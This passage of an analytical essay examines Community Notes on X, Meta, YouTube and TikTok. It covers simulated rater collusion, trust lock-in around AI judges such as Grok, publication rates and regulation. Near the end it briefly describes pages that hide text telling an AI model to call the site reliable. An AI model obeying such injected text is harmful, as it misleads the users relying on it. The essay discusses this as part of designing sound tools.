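Human judging also has serious weaknesses. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes were really helpful. Each main simulation had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings.

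Even in the baseline case, with honest raters and no political polarization, the code held back 30% to 40% of the helpful notes. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, it held back only 1.3%. The two tests differed in other ways, but missing ratings probably account for much of the gap. This strengthens the case for letting AI predict some of the missing ratings.

Truong and colleagues then added raters who worked together to vote down helpful notes favoring one side. These colluding raters had to make up between 5% and 19% of all raters to suppress 90% of the helpful notes they targeted, depending on how polarized the honest raters were and which notes the honest raters chose to rate. When colluding raters made up about 20% of an unpolarized pool, no helpful note on the targeted side got through, while the other side's notes were unaffected.

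X filters out raters who often disagree with the verdicts. This works while cheats are rare, but once there are enough of them, they change the verdicts and the filter no longer catches them. Cheats who voted down every helpful note could break the whole system if they made up about 12% of raters, even without coordinating.

Real attackers would find this harder in some ways. The simulated attackers always recognized a helpful note and always voted against it. The simulation also included X's core formula but not all of its safeguards. And to make up five percent of 1.5 million raters, attackers would need 75,000 accounts. But a group may need far fewer if it concentrates on a few notes, each with perhaps a few dozen ratings.

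Fake raters could not manipulate an AI that ignored ratings, but attackers could still tailor notes to get past it. X has published the prompts for its AI writer's filters. If X used a similar system to decide which notes to publish, an attacker could privately test hundreds of drafts until one passed. An AI that learned from ratings would be open to both attacks, because false ratings would distort what it learned. Attacks by raters at least leave evidence in public data. In the simulations, they cut the share of the targeted side's notes that appeared from around 20% to around 1%, a drop that outsiders could notice.

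### What professional fact-checkers want

*Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) reports on interviews with 29 fact-checkers from organizations operating in 41 countries. The interviews took place between May and September 2025, when AI had written few notes, if any, so the answers reflect experience with other AI tools.

Most saw AI as useful for drafting, summarizing and finding earlier fact-checks, but objected to letting it publish without supervision. One said that "AI alone should not decide what is true or false". Another worried that systems built in one part of the world for users everywhere misread local questions. Many wanted volunteers to handle simple cases, such as an old photograph presented as new, and professionals to handle complex or dangerous ones.

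Bozkurt and colleagues turn this into a plan in which AI sorts the posts and decides who reviews each one. That gives AI more influence than it may seem. If it had judged that the Pratt rumor could be checked simply by reading a results page, it would have sent the rumor to the volunteers, who were deadlocked. The plan does let contributors pass a claim on to experts, which could have resolved the deadlock.

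Fact-checkers have a professional interest in keeping people involved, and platforms would partly fund their work under this plan. But they also know from experience how often AI invents sources, and some welcomed the idea of AI combining conflicting notes so that readers see something instead of nothing.

### Trust lock-in and the owner of the platform

An AI judge could be good at first and still cause problems later. Forethought warns of trust lock-in, where a widely trusted tool keeps that trust without deserving it because it is hard to displace. People adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that many others use. A company may also have its tool praise itself and disparage its rivals. Forethought considers this the main danger for tools that track misinformation.

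Errors are also hard for users to notice. Suppose the established tool is wrong 15% of the time and a new rival only 5%. A user asks 20 questions a month and later learns the truth about one in ten of them elsewhere. She would notice an error from the established tool about once every three months, and one from the rival about once every ten months. Few people would switch because of that difference. If the tool also decides which corrections she sees, she may notice even fewer of its errors.

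This worry applies to X because SpaceXAI both runs Community Notes and makes Grok, the model behind the Community Writer. Requests to Grok also help determine which posts reach AI writers. X prohibits people from using its interfaces or content to train a foundation model, but SpaceXAI has trained a special version of Grok on Community Notes data. Outside programs can't easily match that training.

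For now, human ratings limit what the owner can do with this power. If SpaceXAI trained Grok to avoid embarrassing Elon Musk, volunteers could still write the notes Grok left out, and outsiders could still rerun the public scoring code. If Grok did the judging, one change to the model could determine which notes appear across X. Musk helped spread the Pratt rumor, so a note correcting it would have appeared only if his own company's model had approved it.

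There is no evidence here that anyone has tilted Grok in this way, and it has judged Republicans' posts inaccurate more often than Democrats'. But under the present system, readers don't have to trust the owner not to tilt the judging.

Forethought proposes making such tools open to inspection. X has published the Community Writer's code and prompts, which helps, but prompts don't show what a model learned in training. For an AI judge, X would also need to publish every verdict, including those on the notes it rejected, and let outsiders test the exact version in use. X could also require models from several companies to agree. Their errors are so similar that this would add little accuracy, but it would offer some protection against an owner who secretly biased its model, because that model would start to disagree with the others.

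## Whether platforms adopt and maintain what works

A better rule for publishing notes or a better AI judge has no effect until a platform adopts it and keeps it running. Three of X's largest rivals have copied parts of Community Notes, and their choices show which parts companies want.

### Who copied Community Notes

YouTube began its pilot in the United States in June 2024. It said in *Testing new ways to offer viewers more context and information on videos* that it would invite a limited number of people with channels in good standing to write notes. Search Engine Journal reports that YouTube chose a bridging formula, but that the raters include contractors who already assess its search results and recommendations. Paying raters is one way to avoid the shortage of ratings found on X, because a company can assign contractors to rate notes that volunteers would ignore.

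TikTok launched its version, Footnotes, in the United States in July 2025. According to Free Malaysia Today's *TikTok launches crowd-sourced debunking tool in US* (2025), nearly 80,000 people had qualified as contributors, about one for every 2,100 American users. TikTok kept working with professional fact-checkers alongside Footnotes.

Meta went much further, closing its fact-checking program in the United States and introducing notes based on X's formula. Mark Zuckerberg announced the change in January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump returned to office, and public notes appeared on Facebook, Instagram and Threads that spring. Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026) describes Zuckerberg's reasoning, a return to free expression, as in line with Republican views. The timing makes Meta's decision weak evidence that notes work better than the program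 they replaced.

### Where the 6% figure comes from

The often-cited figure that Meta publishes only 6% of its notes comes from the company itself. Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes* reproduces a September 10, 2025 post in which Meta executive Guy Rosen wrote that more than 70,000 contributors had written more than 15,000 notes, with 6% published. That is about 900 public notes in five months across three of the world's largest platforms.

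The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, from March 2026, is the main document that repeats it. Meta funds the Board to review its moderation decisions, and had asked it which countries to leave out of an expansion abroad. The opinion doesn't support the claim Laprevotte cites it for, that Meta found its own system too slow and too vulnerable to manipulation to expand. The doubts about delays, low volume and manipulation are the Board's, while Meta said it had detected no gaming of the program. The Board neither endorsed nor opposed expansion. It didn't evaluate the American program because Meta had given it only some high-level figures, in confidence.

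Six months later, Meta started testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. People there can sign up to contribute, but the public can't see their notes yet. Meta says that once it is confident the product works well, it will consider publishing notes and "transitioning away" from fact-checkers in those countries.

### What Meta's newer numbers mean

With the Latin American announcement, Meta said that its American program had 1.4 million contributors and had produced more than 50,000 notes, and that over 200 million people in the United States saw a note in July 2026. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, treats the 50,000 as published notes. That is probably right, because Meta's *Helpful Community Notes* lists around 50 notes from the past 24 hours alone. If Meta meant notes written, a 6% publication rate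 would leave only 3,000 public ones, or about six a day since the launch. If Mündges is right, output has grown more than fiftyfold in a year.

The figure of 1.4 million contributors needs more caution, because it may include inactive people. Social Media Today reported that by September 2025 Meta had admitted over 250,000 contributors, of whom about 70,000 (28%) were active. If the 1.4 million also counts everyone admitted, and the same share is active, around 390,000 people take part.

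Mündges compares the 50,000 notes with the 49.3 million pieces of content in the European Union that carried a fact-check label in 2025. The comparison is misleading because one note can cover many posts. Mündges attributes the gap to software that can copy a fact-check label to every duplicate of a post, whereas he says each duplicate needs its own note. But Meta says it also adds notes to identical or nearly identical posts in the same app if enough contributors agree. Still, each note would have to cover almost 1,000 posts on average to match the European total.

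Meta responds to such criticism in Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact checking* by saying that it now labels twice as many American posts a day as it did under fact-checking. That may well be true, but the total doesn't show which posts get labeled. Indicator looked up the Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's American bureau had debunked since April 2025 and found a note on just 3.0% of them, compared with 20.5% for X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta says its program is young and needs time, but the gap between the two platforms suggests that adopting X's formula isn't enough to get the same results.

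Like X, Meta notifies some of the people who reposted or commented on a post before its note appeared. This partly makes up for late notes, but it can't reach people who only read the post. Accepting notes from AI programs helped to nearly double the number of public notes on X, but Meta has so far refused to accept them. Meta lets people use AI to help write a note, but a person has to submit it.

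### Exporting the formula

The formula may work less well in other countries. It finds the one division that best explains past ratings, which may not be the one that matters most. An expert told the Oversight Board that if contributors in some country rated notes according to which soccer star a post supported, the formula would favor notes that fans of rival stars agree on. The Board fears that the formula could also publish notes targeting a minority that the larger groups dislike.

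The Board also worries about how quickly notes appear in a crisis. It cites an analysis of five prominent accounts that spread falsehoods on X during the 2024 riots in Britain after the Southport stabbings. One of the 1,060 posts those accounts shared at the height of the riots received a note.

It therefore advised Meta to leave out countries with repressive governments, organized disinformation networks or continuing conflicts. Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* quotes the International Fact-Checking Network's objection that the test includes such countries, including Nicaragua, which has abolished elections and detains dissidents. The test does limit the damage, since no notes appear. But in a statement that September, the Oversight Board (2026) said it was still waiting for Meta's criteria for choosing countries, and asked for data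 on the American program before any expansion. Mündges points out that Meta also hasn't said what publication rate or speed would count as success, or what result would persuade it to keep the fact-checkers.

### Volunteers who stop writing

Even X, which has run notes the longest, has trouble keeping its contributors writing. Indicator (2025) found that they wrote 26% fewer notes in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024, while the number of accounts that wrote at least one note in a month fell by only 8.4%. The average active writer therefore produced about 19% fewer notes (0.74 / 0.916 = 0.81), which accounts for most of the decline. AI programs didn't start until September, so they can't have caused much of it, but Grok's fact-checks, which began in March, may have.

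Japan was an exception, as the average number of people writing notes in Japanese grew by 8%. Raters are also far more likely to find these notes helpful than they are the average note, which fits the theory that failure discourages volunteers. Laprevotte cites research in which people whose first note was published were far more likely to write another. If each note has a 10% chance of being published, a volunteer who writes five has a 59% chance of having none published (0.9⁵). At Meta's 6% publication rate, the chance is 73%.

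People whose first note succeeds may be more skilled or more committed, so the research doesn't prove that rejection drives the others away. If rejection does drive people away, a strict threshold blocks current notes and also leads to fewer future ones, and a looser rule would help the program survive.

### Does accuracy pay?

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited regulation, argues that platforms have commercial reasons to be accurate, because users who feel misled will eventually leave and advertisers don't want their products next to obvious falsehoods. It also cites research in which feedback based on trust made people more engaged. On this view, X invests in Community Notes because trust is a competitive advantage.

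Saving money could also explain the same investment. Social Media Today points out that a million volunteers reduce the work X has to pay outside contractors to do. Renée DiResta and Alexios Mantzarlis made a related complaint to the Oversight Board, calling the writing and rating of notes unpaid "data labor" that benefits platforms.

Both explanations predict that companies will adopt notes, so the spread of notes isn't evidence for one over the other. They differ on what a company will do when accuracy reduces the attention its platform gets. Meta has faced that choice. Under its American fact-checking program, a "false" rating reduced a post's reach. A note reduces neither the post's reach nor what its author can earn from it. Meta gave up the ratings, which were the stronger tool, and kept notes, which lose it less attention, though politics may have mattered as much as profit.

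Advertisers do seem to care, since Meta doesn't show ads next to posts with notes. But their concern may achieve little, because an advertiser whose ad appears elsewhere in the feed has no commercial reason to mind if the false post keeps spreading. Contributors also can't add notes to the ads themselves.

There is strong direct evidence that feeds designed to hold attention do so. In the 2020 election experiment, people given a chronological feed spent less time on Facebook and Instagram than those who kept the default feed. The evidence that accuracy keeps users is weaker, partly because it would take years to collect. Suppose that showing false posts to fewer people immediately reduces a platform's viewing time by 1%, but persuades an extra 0.5% of users to stay each year. By the third year, viewing time would be higher than it would have been without the change. In a one-month trial,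 however, the company would see a loss of 1% and a gain of about 0.04%, and would probably drop the idea.

So R Street's argument works best for corrections that lose platforms almost no attention, such as notes. It gives much less reason to expect companies to change their feeds.

### Tools that need nobody's permission

Independent developers could avoid all this by building tools that work on any website. Forethought's notes for the whole web are one example. Hypothes.is, a free nonprofit tool, has let people attach comments to web pages for more than a decade, but few readers have ever seen one of these comments.

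Software like this usually comes as a browser extension, and extensions rarely spread. Ad blockers are the main exception, with perhaps 30% of internet users, but an ad blocker helps its user from the first minute, whoever else has one. An annotation tool is nearly useless until many other people have it too. Suppose a page has 10,000 readers and one in every 1,000 people with the tool writes a note:

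| Who writes the notes | Views of notes if everyone has the tool | Views of notes if 1% have it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 notes × 10,000 readers = 100,000 | 0.1 notes × 100 readers = 10 |
| AI, 10 notes per page | 10 notes × 10,000 readers = 100,000 | 10 notes × 100 readers = 1,000 |

With human writers, a tool with 1% of the users produces 0.01% of the benefit, because it has fewer writers as well as fewer readers. AI writers raise that to 1%, which could be enough to make the tool worth installing for its first users. A developer could also concentrate the first users in one place, for example by covering only the day's 20 most popular posts on a single forum. Ratings would still be scarce, though, unless AI predicted those too.

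Another way around the problem is to put the tool inside an AI assistant that people already use. Anyone can write a plug-in for some assistants, and an official listing from the AI company would help people find it. But users still have to look for the plug-in and switch it on, as they do with an extension. Building the tool in by default would reach far more people, as Grok's roughly 8,000 fact-check requests a day on X suggest, but the developer would then depend on the AI company's consent.

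Assistants also have a security problem that a simple annotation tool doesn't. An assistant that reads every page its user visits will encounter pages designed to manipulate it, perhaps with hidden text telling it to say the site is reliable. If an assistant checks pages only when asked, it helps only people who already have doubts.

### What the law can compel

Governments could force platforms to act, and the European Union has tried harder than most. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create for elections and public debate. These platforms must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user, keep a public archive of ads and give researchers access to data. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. The act doesn't ban falsehoods that are otherwise legal, or specify how a platform should weight replies in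 its feed or how quickly a correction should appear.

The European Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly to examine whether Community Notes worked well enough against manipulation in the EU. Two years later it fined X €120 million on other grounds. It found that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts were verified, that its ad archive was inadequate, and that X obstructed researchers who wanted public data. Regulators can show fairly easily that an archive lacks required information, but it is much harder to prove that notes are too slow when no law sets a required speed.

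The right to a feed without profiling probably does little for accuracy. Such a feed could be chronological, and the chronological feeds in the 2020 experiment did not change political knowledge.

Disclosure rules look more useful. Mündges could count Europe's fact-check labels only because Meta reports them under an EU code of conduct on disinformation. He knows of no similar figure for Meta's old American program. Joining the EU code is voluntary, however, and X left it in 2023. Meta told the Oversight Board that it planned to release downloadable data comparable to X's, but in September 2026 it was still working out how to share information about its notes. The Board can ask for the data but can't fine Meta for withholding it.

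The R Street Institute sees Community Notes as proof that companies improve without being forced to. That fairly describes how notes began, but market pressure hasn't yet made Meta publish its ratings, and without them outsiders can't tell whether its version works. There are good reasons to be wary of broad laws. The Oversight Board notes that governments have used broad "fake news" bills as a pretext for censoring journalists and dissidents. A law that only requires platforms to publish data on ratings and delays carries less of that risk, because no official has to decide which posts are true.

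### What cheaper AI development would change

If AI does much of the work of building such tools, as Forethought expects, it would help most where labor is the obstacle. A few people could build and maintain an annotation tool for the whole web, and AI writers could fill it with annotations before it had many users. Platforms that avoid fact-checking because of its cost might also do more of it.

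Better AI would help much less with getting permission from platforms. Meta could accept AI-written notes today at little cost, since outsiders would build the programs, but it has chosen not to. A platform also loses attention when it shows popular falsehoods to fewer people, and cheaper software would not reduce that loss.

Finding users might even become harder. If AI makes it ten times cheaper to build a fact-checking tool, there may be ten times as many, competing for the same readers and default place in a browser or assistant. Readers would also have to work out which to trust.

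Research on the platforms also depends on what data they release. Laprevotte, working alone, could test a new publication rule on more than 850,000 notes because X releases its ratings. AI could make such studies much quicker, but nobody outside Meta can run one on Meta's notes until the company publishes the data or a government forces it to.
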